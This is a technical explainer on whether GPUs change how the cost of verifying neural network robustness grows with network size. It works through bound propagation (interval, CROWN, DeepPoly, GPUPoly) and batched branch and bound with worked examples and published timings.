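# GPU-accelerated neural network verification: does faster hardware change how cost grows with network size?

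## What is being verified, and what would count as a change in growth?

Neural network verification uses a program, called a verifier, to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given region. The verifier tries either to prove the stated property or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it. Researchers have used verifiers on image classifiers, controllers, and the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Early verifiers ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), but since about 2020 the strongest have run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a modern verifier's work.

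VNN-COMP is an annual neural network verification competition in which teams choose between CPU and GPU machines of equal rental cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. Ten ran on a GPU machine, and the other three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. But the ranking doesn't separate the effect of the chip from that of the algorithms written for it, and it doesn't show how running time changes as networks get bigger. A GPU might divide the running time by a constant factor, which is the same at every network size, or it might change the growth rate, which is how fast the time rises as the network grows.

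### The property

A network trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the network correctly labels one photograph, x₀, as a cat. Local robustness means that it still labels the photograph as a cat after any small change. A change is small if it moves each of the 3,072 numbers up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius. A common value of ε is 2/255, which is two steps on the 256-level brightness scale of a digital image.

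Let f(x) be the score the network gives to "cat" minus the highest score it gives to any other class. The property to prove is then

f(x) > 0 for every x within ε of x₀ in each coordinate.

Testing cannot settle this. Even if brightness is limited to whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers has five possible values, so the region holds 5 to the power 3,072 pictures, a number more than 2,100 digits long. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead states the task as finding the minimum of f over the region. If that minimum is above zero, the property holds.

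### Stable and unstable neurons

Minimising f would be easy if the network were a linear function, but its activation functions make it nonlinear. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies an activation function. In the networks that matter most here, this is the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative z with 0.

A ReLU neuron is stable over a region of inputs if z keeps the same sign throughout. If z is always positive, the neuron outputs z, and if z is always negative, it outputs zero, so in both cases its behaviour is a single straight line. A neuron is unstable if z can take either sign within the region, which means the bend in the ReLU falls inside it.

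Whether a neuron is unstable depends on both the neuron and the input region. Suppose a neuron has z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.3, and both inputs equal 0.5 in the example being verified. With a radius of 0.1, z ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the neuron is stable. With a radius of 0.2, z ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the same neuron is unstable.

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and verification becomes easy. But *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N of these activation patterns, which is why verifiers cannot simply enumerate them. Stable neurons have only one possible state, so the exponent is the number of unstable neurons, and 30 of those allow up to about a billion patterns.

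### Sound, complete, and the compromise between them

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Nobody wants an unsound verifier, but many useful methods are incomplete. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum of f. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If it is negative, the verifier can only return "unknown", because the true minimum might still be positive (0.4, say, when the computed bound is −1.2).

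Bound propagation is the standard way to get such a number with little computation. It passes simple guaranteed bounds through the network layer by layer, without examining individual inputs. Most of the GPU tools are based on CROWN, which uses linear functions as the bounds.

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. When the bound on a problem is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into two subproblems and bounds each separately. It typically splits on one unstable neuron, assuming the neuron is active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. It keeps splitting undecided subproblems until every remaining one has a positive bound or it finds a counterexample.

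### NP-completeness

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the theorem is about searching for a counterexample, which means deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running the network on it. Finding one, or ruling one out, is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of setting true/false variables so that every three-entry clause in a list contains at least one true entry.

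The proof builds a network out of the formula. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the entries of one clause. A single ReLU then computes whether the clause holds:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This gives 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the y values, and the formula has a solution exactly when that sum can reach the number of clauses. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. VNN-COMP has a benchmark based on the same idea, which encodes formulas of up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer.

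In plain terms, the theorem means that nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in time bounded by a fixed power of its size, and that such a method would also solve a great many other famous problems. It does not prove that exponential time is necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical use for verification. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

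NP-completeness is also a result about worst-case networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves a hardness result that still holds after small random changes to the weights, but the result does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms when the input dimension is fixed or the number of unstable neurons is bounded. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks.

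### Where the time goes

For a verifier that uses branch and bound, the running time is roughly

total time = (number of subproblems) × (time to bound one) ÷ (number bounded at once).

For example, if a verifier had to solve a million subproblems that each took ten milliseconds, solving them one at a time would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Solving a thousand at once would reduce the total to ten seconds if each batch still took ten milliseconds.

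Hardware directly affects only the last two terms. Faster arithmetic shortens the time to bound one subproblem, and more arithmetic units and memory raise the number the verifier can bound at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the library underneath α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, can process up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in a single GPU pass. The first term depends instead on the network, the region, how tight the bounds are, and which neurons the verifier chooses to split. Better algorithms can lower it, as can training the network differently.

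The chip also has an indirect effect, because it influences which algorithms are worth running. Before GPUs, branch and bound usually relied on linear-programming (LP) solvers, which are general programs for optimising under linear constraints. These solvers take full account of the assumptions that splitting introduces, but they are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. The original form of CROWN runs very well on a GPU but could not use those assumptions, and Wang and colleagues note that this led to looser bounds and unnecessary splits. Moving to a GPU could therefore shrink the second term and raise the third but make the first worse, although Wang and colleagues' own method fixes this problem with CROWN.

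Comparisons are misleading when the runs process different workloads and nobody notices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin first measured a 27-fold advantage for their multi-GPU scheme, then found that it was spurious because their single-GPU runs were automatically enlarging batches and pruning subproblems, while the multi-GPU runs were not.

### Three curves that people confuse

When someone says that verification "scales better" on a GPU, they could be talking about any of three graphs.

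CROWN computes a single bound in polynomial time, so a plot of that time against network size looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A constant-factor speedup lowers the line without changing its slope, while a change in the growth rate changes the slope. For instance, if the cost went from the cube of the layer width to the square, doubling the width would multiply the time by four instead of eight.

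Another curve plots the number of subproblems against network size. New hardware alone does not change this curve, because the same algorithm making the same splits produces the same subproblems on any chip. A different algorithm can change it by a constant factor, for example by halving the count at every size, or it can change the growth rate. The growth rate would change if the count used to double with every additional unstable neuron and now doubled with every third one. At thirty unstable neurons, that would cut the count from about a billion subproblems to about a thousand, and the gap would widen as unstable neurons were added.

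The graph that gets the most attention plots the share of problems solved within a time limit. The competition's scores work the same way. Under the rules Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns none, and there is no bonus for speed. A problem that needs one second more than the limit counts the same as one that would take a century. Making every run ten times faster therefore has the same effect on this graph as making the time limit ten times longer. How much the share rises depends on how many of the benchmark's problems needed slightly more time than the old limit allowed.

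A constant-factor speedup can greatly increase the share of problems solved, while an improvement in growth can leave that share unchanged if the benchmark contains only very easy and hopeless problems. On a graph of the share solved against network size, a constant factor moves the point where the share collapses towards larger networks, as a longer time limit would. Establishing a change in growth therefore requires comparing running times across network sizes. A method that becomes ten times faster at every size has gained only a constant factor, but if it becomes ten times faster on small networks and a thousand times faster on large ones, its running time grows more slowly than before over the sizes tested.

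### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

All three graphs have network size on the horizontal axis. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the network's weights and biases. Parameter count is a reasonable measure for the time to compute one bound, because a pass has to use all the weights, but it is a poor measure for the number of subproblems.

An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 300 neurons and 13,305 parameters, according to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024). Yet the first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VGG-16, an image classifier also in the competition, has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many. Its benchmark properties range from those that allow a single pixel to change to those that allow all 150,528 input values to change. Parameter count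 cannot explain any difference in difficulty between these properties, because the network is the same for all of them.

A network can grow without becoming harder to verify. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose first layers map the entire input region to a single point, so the remaining layers receive a constant input, however deep and wide they are. Four of the five verifiers they tried solved all five such problems in under six seconds on average (the fifth could not read the networks). A network can also be made harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Relusplitter, a tool whose output is another of the competition's benchmarks, does this by rewriting a network so that formerly stable neurons become unstable.

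The radius and the input dimension matter largely because they create unstable neurons. Moving every input by up to ε can shift a neuron's weighted sum by up to ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. Suppose the radius is 0.01 and the neuron is the earlier one, whose sum is 0.3 at the example. If it has two inputs of weight 1 or −1, the sum stays between 0.28 and 0.32. With forty such inputs, the sum can range from −0.1 to 0.7, which makes the neuron unstable. Low dimension also helps because a verifier can split the input region itself, which works for five inputs but is infeasible for 3,072.

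The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to verification difficulty than the number of parameters. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which studies properties that compare several runs of a network, used models of similar depth and layer structure and found that the CIFAR model had far more unstable neurons, which enlarged the search. But the count alone does not determine difficulty. Troxell and colleagues also measured an effective dimension, which is close to 1 when the margin f responds to a single input and close to r when it responds equally to r of them. When the effective dimension was small, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts. Some of their problems stayed hard even with a very low effective dimension because the bounds were loose. Many of these instances are synthetic, built to isolate one cause at a time,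 so they are better evidence of what can make a problem hard than of what usually does.

Network size sometimes affects verification in practice, though the evidence is hard to interpret. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove. They used 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds. At a radius of 2/255, widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.58% to 14.33%. At 8/255, the rate barely changed, from 1.34% to 1.32%. The larger radius had fewer timeouts, but the networks for the two radii were trained separately. Those trained for 8/255 also misclassify over 40% of the images before any perturbation, and these are settled at once because each image is its own counterexample.

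## How does bound propagation work, and what does one pass cost on a GPU?

Branch and bound needs a guaranteed lower bound on f for every subproblem, and in most GPU verifiers bound propagation supplies it. A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is large enough to show how the main methods differ. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂.

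The property to prove is f > 0. If both weighted sums are positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, h₁ + h₂ equals that one, which is also at most 2. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.5, so the property holds.

### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation works forward from the input, giving each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite choices. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

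In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 2. The lower bound on f is 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that f is positive.

The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so no input makes both reach 2. Intervals give each neuron's range but not which inputs produce which values, so the calculation has to allow for both extremes at once.

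But intervals take little arithmetic to compute. For a layer of n neurons with n inputs each, computing both ends of every range takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the layer once on an ordinary input. The total for L such layers grows as L·n².

### The two lines and the backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It bounds each neuron with linear functions instead of single numbers. DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues' *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), uses almost the same linear bounds under different names.

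Suppose the weighted input z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Stable neurons need no approximation.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. CROWN starts from the output, f = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. Both neurons enter with a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on each of them:

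f ≥ 3.5 − [0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1] − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 1.5 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. Since x₁ is at most 1, f is at least 0.5, which proves the property. Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly with the same two neurons and get the matching result. Substitution shows that h₁ + h₂ is at most 3, while intervals give an upper bound of 4.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution one layer at a time. At each layer it holds a row of coefficients, one per neuron. It takes the lower line for neurons with positive coefficients and the upper line for those with negative ones. It multiplies each coefficient by the slope of its line and adds the constants to a running total. It then multiplies the row by the layer's weight matrix to get the coefficients for the layer before. At the input, this leaves a linear bound f(x) ≥ a·x + c.

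Minimising a linear function over a box takes no search. Each input moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, so the minimum is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

CROWN's lower bound of 0.5 is still 1 below the true minimum. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, both weighted inputs equal 1 and both neurons output 1, but the upper line gives 1.5 for each neuron, so each contributes 0.5 to the error.

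### Tunable slopes

The lower line's slope, α, can vary. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. They compared this with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope. On networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the new rule gave certified radii 19% to 26% larger and took about twice as long.

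The smallest area does not always give the best bound, though. The lower bound on f above cannot show this, because it uses only upper lines and so contains no α. Suppose the property were f < 4 instead. Proving it needs an upper bound on f, and that uses the lower lines:

f ≤ 3.5 − α₁(x₁ + x₂) − α₂(x₁ − x₂).

The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 3.5 plus twice the larger of α₁ and α₂. The two candidate areas are equal here, so Zhang and colleagues' rule picks a slope of 1, and the bound is 5.5. A slope of 0 gives 3.5, which is exactly the true maximum and proves the property. (Plain intervals also give 3.5, so CROWN with badly chosen slopes can do worse than the cheaper method.)

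α-CROWN finds good slopes automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat every α as an adjustable parameter, compute how the bound responds to each one, and move them all in the direction that tightens it. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, and it runs on the same software. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and keep the best result. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, tuning multiplies the cost of a pass by a constant.

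Tuning the slopes also closes most of the gap between CROWN's bounds and those from the LP solvers that earlier verifiers used. An LP verifier keeps the upper line and both extreme lower lines (slopes 0 and 1) for each unstable neuron, then uses a solver to find the exact minimum. Xu and colleagues explain that if the ranges l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP. α-CROWN can also give a better bound than the LP, because its slopes can tighten the ranges of neurons in earlier layers, which the LP keeps fixed.

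In the example, the LP bound on f is also 0.5. Removing the remaining error requires splitting, and β-CROWN adds the resulting constraints to the same backward pass.

### Counting the operations

A dense layer connects each of its neurons to every neuron in the layer before. In a network of L dense layers with n neurons each, the backward pass for the output multiplies a row of n coefficients by an n-by-n weight matrix once per layer. Each product takes n² multiplications, so the pass takes about L·n².

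But the pass needs the bounds l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. The tightest way to get them within CROWN is to run a backward pass from each hidden neuron as if it were the output. For the n neurons in layer k, the coefficients form an n-by-n matrix. Multiplying this by a weight matrix takes n³ multiplications, and this is repeated for about k layers, so layer k takes about k·n³. Summing over all L layers gives roughly L²·n³/2. Zhang and colleagues report the same growth, L²·n³, for CROWN, and later papers report it for DeepPoly.

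For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons each, the output pass needs about 10 million multiplications, and the passes for the hidden neurons need about 50 billion. Doubling the width multiplies the first figure by four and the second by eight. Doubling the depth doubles the first and quadruples the second.

A verifier can reduce computation by using interval arithmetic to compute the ranges of the hidden neurons and running only the last backward pass. Total computation then grows as L·n², but the lines bounding each activation are further apart, so the final bound is looser.

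Zhang and colleagues timed full CROWN on a single CPU core. It averaged 1.4 seconds on a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer and 49 seconds on a six-layer network with 2,048. Each time covers a binary search for the largest radius CROWN could certify, which runs the whole calculation several times.

A GPU does the same L²·n³ operations, but more of them per second. When a network's matrices are too small to occupy all of the chip's arithmetic units, widening the layers uses idle units, so the time may barely rise. Once all the units are busy, the time grows with the operation count. A benchmark limited to small networks could therefore wrongly suggest that the GPU improves the growth rate.

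### Why matrix products suit a GPU and LP solvers have not

*An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) explains that a GPU's cores share control units and work in batches, while a CPU's few powerful cores suit steps that must run in sequence. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, which the GPU can compute in any order using the same series of multiplications and additions for each. Each weight the GPU loads is used for n rows. During branch and bound, the same loaded weights can also be used for coefficients from many subproblems.

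The two classical ways to solve a linear program are the simplex method and interior-point methods. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow, and each step depends on the one before. Interior-point methods take fewer, larger steps through the inside of the region, but each step solves a large system of equations, usually by factorising a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros). *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) points out that sparse problems lack the uniform memory layout that makes dense matrix arithmetic fast on a GPU.

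Lu and Yang measured GPU speedups on 383 problems from MIPLIB, a standard collection of optimisation problems. The speedup for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector grew with problem size. The speedup for Cholesky factorisation, which interior-point methods use, was much smaller and followed no consistent pattern with size. LDL factorisation had little or no speedup on average.

Newer solvers avoid factorisation. PDLP and its GPU successors use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which takes many steps, each needing little compute, that consist of sparse matrix-vector products and simple vector operations. Examples include *cuPDLPx* (2025) and the solver in Lu and Tang's *H-PDLP* (2026), which can also certify that an LP has no solution. Such certificates could help in verification, because splitting sometimes creates subproblems that no input satisfies, and Xu and colleagues found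 that plain bound propagation cannot detect all of them.

GPUs have also begun to help with interior-point methods. NVIDIA, which sells GPUs, reports that on a public test set its GPU version was 8.8 times as fast as an open-source CPU solver and twice as fast as one commercial CPU solver, but slower than another commercial CPU solver, which was 1.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the leading LP solvers as mostly CPU-based.

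LP solvers can now use a GPU, but this may matter less for verification than it seems. Every LP has a dual, a second problem whose feasible solutions each give a valid bound on the first. Xu and colleagues note that CROWN's slopes correspond to the variables of this dual. α-CROWN is therefore already a gradient method for the verification LP, and it runs through the network's own layers, while a general solver works on one large sparse matrix. A general solver would also treat the hidden ranges as fixed.

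The closest competitor is *B³-PWL* (2026), which solves batches of LPs on the GPU inside branch and bound. It is designed for optimisation problems with piecewise-linear functions, a class that includes ReLU. Comparing such a solver with α-CROWN on the same networks would show whether the general approach is competitive.

### GPUPoly

DeepPoly ran on CPUs. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it for a GPU as GPUPoly, which produces equally precise bounds. They wrote their own matrix routines, mainly because standard libraries waste work on convolutional networks, but also to keep the bounds valid despite rounding error, which more than doubled the arithmetic.

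A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, so most entries in its row of coefficients are zero. GPUPoly first calculates which neurons can have nonzero coefficients, then packs their coefficients into a small dense block and multiplies only the blocks. In the paper's illustration, one neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and on 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. Storing whole rows exhausted the GPU's memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

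The saving shrinks with depth because the windows grow. Each layer with a 3-by-3 filter widens the window by two pixels, so after fifteen such layers it is 31 pixels wide, nearly the full width of a CIFAR-10 image.

GPUPoly also reduces computation through early termination. It first runs fast interval propagation through the whole network. If the intervals show that a neuron is stable, its ReLU needs no approximation, so a tighter range would not improve any later bound, and GPUPoly removes that neuron's row from the coefficient matrix. It keeps checking during the backward pass and drops more rows as soon as their neurons turn out to be stable, without loosening the final result.

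Early termination makes the amount of computation depend on the network's behaviour as well as its size. A backward pass for one row takes up to L·n² operations, so the total is roughly L·n² times the number of rows that remain. GPUPoly therefore does little more computation than interval propagation if interval bounds determine the sign of nearly every neuron's input, and as much as full DeepPoly if they determine almost none.

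Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on sixteen networks, using an Nvidia V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory. The six largest were residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. GPUPoly handles the two branches of each skip separately and adds their coefficients where the branches meet.

The comparison was with CROWN-IBP, a variant of CROWN that needs less computation and uses interval arithmetic to bound the values of hidden neurons. Each residual network classified the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the images it classified correctly were the candidates for proof. Two networks were trained with PGD, which uses attacked images but does not aim to make proofs easier. The other four were trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training.

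| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Candidates | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | GPUPoly median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
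| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

GPUPoly proved 2,300 of these cases and CROWN-IBP proved 581. These counts are a fair comparison, but CROWN-IBP's running times on these networks aren't, because Müller and colleagues had to write their own version of CROWN-IBP and left out optimisations such as batching.

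The paper's best-known result, 34.5 milliseconds for a network of almost a million neurons, is a median. For certified networks, the slowest cases took orders of magnitude longer because early termination sometimes failed. Training also made the network in the 34.5-millisecond result less accurate, and it classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly.

Training made a large difference for the two versions of ResNet18. Both have the same number of neurons and ran on the same chip, but the median time was 397 seconds for one and 16.9 milliseconds for the other, a factor of about 23,500. The faster network also had the larger radius.

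### From 41 hours to 16.9 milliseconds

*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original DeepPoly took about 29 hours to analyze a single image on a ResNet18 trained with DiffAI at a radius of 0.002, and about 41 hours at 8/255. These times are more naturally compared with GPUPoly's time for ResNet18 than with the better-known figure for ResNet34.

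| Verifier | Training of the ResNet18 | Radius | Processor | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | DiffAI | 0.002 | 24-core CPU | 29 hours (one image) |
| DeepPoly | DiffAI | 8/255 | 24-core CPU | 41 hours (one image) |
| GPUPoly | DiffAI | 8/255 | V100 GPU | 16.9 ms (median) |
| GPUPoly | PGD | 1/500 (0.002) | V100 GPU | 397 s (median) |

At 8/255, with the same kind of training and the same number of neurons, DeepPoly's 41 hours on a 24-core CPU is about 8.7 million times as long as GPUPoly's 16.9 milliseconds on a GPU. Faster hardware can't explain a gap that large. Most of it comes from early termination, which lets GPUPoly skip nearly all the backward passes on an easy network, while DeepPoly carries them out in full.

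The PGD-trained network gives a rough idea of how GPUPoly performs without early termination. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, a poster about the same system, Serre, Müller and colleagues describe PGD-trained networks as an exception, where GPUPoly has "the same runtime as DeepPoly". Given the 29 hours, "DeepPoly" cannot refer to the CPU program here, so they probably mean that early termination saves almost nothing on these networks.

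At the matching radius of 0.002, 29 hours is about 260 times as long as 397 seconds. This ratio is only an estimate, because the networks were trained differently and it compares the time for one image with a median. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, since GPUPoly's packed blocks still speed it up and its protection against rounding error slows it down.

Müller and colleagues also ran DeepPoly themselves on a 14-core CPU, using six smaller networks and 500 images. The paper's text reports that GPUPoly was up to 250 times faster on normally trained networks, but the median times it lists imply a speed-up of about 900 to 1,900 times on those networks and about 22,000 to 68,000 times on networks with certified training. Both groups of networks were tested on the same processors, so the hardware cannot explain why the speed-up was so much larger with certified training.

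Zhong and colleagues slowed the growth in cost without using a GPU. Their verifier, BBPoly, divides the network into blocks and stores a linear summary of each one. In its fastest form, the summaries refer directly to the network's input, so a backward pass goes through the layers of its own block and then straight to the input. With blocks of fixed size, the cost grows as L·n³ instead of L²·n³.

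This version averaged 984 seconds per image, or about 16 minutes, on the same CPU that needed 41 hours for DeepPoly. It gives up precision for that speed. It proved 29 of 46 candidates (63%) on ResNet18, while GPUPoly proved 72% of its own larger set.

### Bounds loosen with depth

All these methods run in polynomial time, but their bounds may be too loose to prove anything. On a six-layer MNIST network with about 3,000 neurons, CROWN-IBP took a median of 130 microseconds per image and proved none of 9,844 candidates. GPUPoly took about 9 milliseconds and proved 7,291.

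Interval bounds can loosen exponentially with the number of layers. Suppose every layer turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), with no ReLUs. Every two layers double both numbers, so after twenty layers, inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −1,024 and 1,024. Interval propagation doubles the range at every layer and gives bounds of ±1,048,576. CROWN gives the exact bounds here because the network is linear.

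With ReLUs, CROWN loses some precision at each unstable neuron, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. For a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 2, the upper line is 1 above the ReLU at z = 0. If looseness in earlier layers widens the computed range to ±4, the gap becomes 2. The wider gap loosens the ranges in the next layer and can make stable neurons look unstable.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much the hidden ranges matter. Their method for splitting a network across two GPUs replaced some of CROWN's hidden ranges with intervals. They compared its lower bounds with those of ordinary CROWN on three MNIST networks from the competition, all 256 neurons wide. The largest difference was negligible on the shallowest network, which needed no replacement. It was 5.64 on a network with twice as many layers and 792 on one with three times as many. All the bounds were valid, but a lower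 bound hundreds of units too low will rarely prove a property.

Faster hardware makes it practical to compute hidden ranges with CROWN itself, which is why GPUPoly could prove so much more than CROWN-IBP, but it cannot make a given set of lines tighter. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, GPUPoly left 175 of 823 candidates undecided. Some of those images may have real counterexamples. For the others, running the same pass on a faster chip would only return the same inconclusive bound sooner, so a verifier has to tune the slopes or split the problem.

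## How does a GPU run branch and bound, and how much of the speed-up is due to the hardware?

A small change to the earlier example makes a single CROWN pass fail. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) as before, with both inputs between −1 and 1, but let f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, the true minimum of f is 0.5 and the property f > 0 holds. CROWN's lower bound is −0.5, which neither proves nor disproves the property.

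Branch and bound settles it by splitting on h₁. In the subproblem where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and only h₂ needs its upper line:

f ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.5.

That half is proved. In the half where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, so

f ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5.

This is still inconclusive, so the verifier splits the half again, on h₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = 2.5 − 2x₁. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then f = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. In both cases f is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. The verifier ends with three subproblems and has computed five bounds, one for the whole box and four for its pieces.

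### The batched loop

A real network can need hundreds of thousands of bounds. A CPU verifier traditionally computes them one at a time, or a few at a time on separate cores. The GPU verifiers Fast-and-Complete, from Xu and colleagues, and β-CROWN, from Wang and colleagues, use almost the same loop as each other:

1. Bound f over the whole region. If the bound is positive, stop. Otherwise, put the region on a list of open subproblems.
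2. Take a batch of subproblems off the list and choose one unstable neuron to split in each.
3. Bound all the resulting children in one GPU pass.
4. Discard the children with positive bounds and put the rest on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty or a counterexample turns up.

The verifier can look for counterexamples with little extra work. Each linear bound reaches its minimum at a particular input, and running the network on that input shows whether f is negative there.

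The children differ only in their neurons' ranges, the lines those ranges produce, and the splits, so the verifier can stack their coefficients and multiply the whole stack by each weight matrix. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) fill each batch with the subproblems that have the lowest bounds. Each batch holds between 100 and 1,600 subproblems and produces twice as many children.

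Splitting a neuron can also narrow the ranges of all neurons in later layers. Recomputing those ranges gives tighter bounds, but on a medium-sized convolutional network it can take thousands of extra calculations per subproblem. De Palma and colleagues ran up to 45,000 such calculations at once on a GPU and still found it better to compute the hidden ranges once, for the original region, and reuse them. Wang and colleagues made the same choice, updating only the range of the neuron being split. Both teams accepted looser bounds, and therefore more splitting, because each subproblem then took much less time.

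### How β-CROWN uses a split

Splitting on a ReLU replaces it with a straight line in each subproblem, which removes that neuron's approximation error. It also shrinks the region, because each subproblem contains only the inputs on one side of the split. Plain CROWN gains from the removed error but doesn't account for the smaller region, since it always minimises its final linear function over the whole input box.

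Suppose the backward pass ends with −x₁ − 0.5x₂ in a subproblem that assumes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Over the whole box, the minimum is −1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. That point is outside the subproblem, because x₁ + x₂ is 2 there. Within the subproblem, the minimum is −0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

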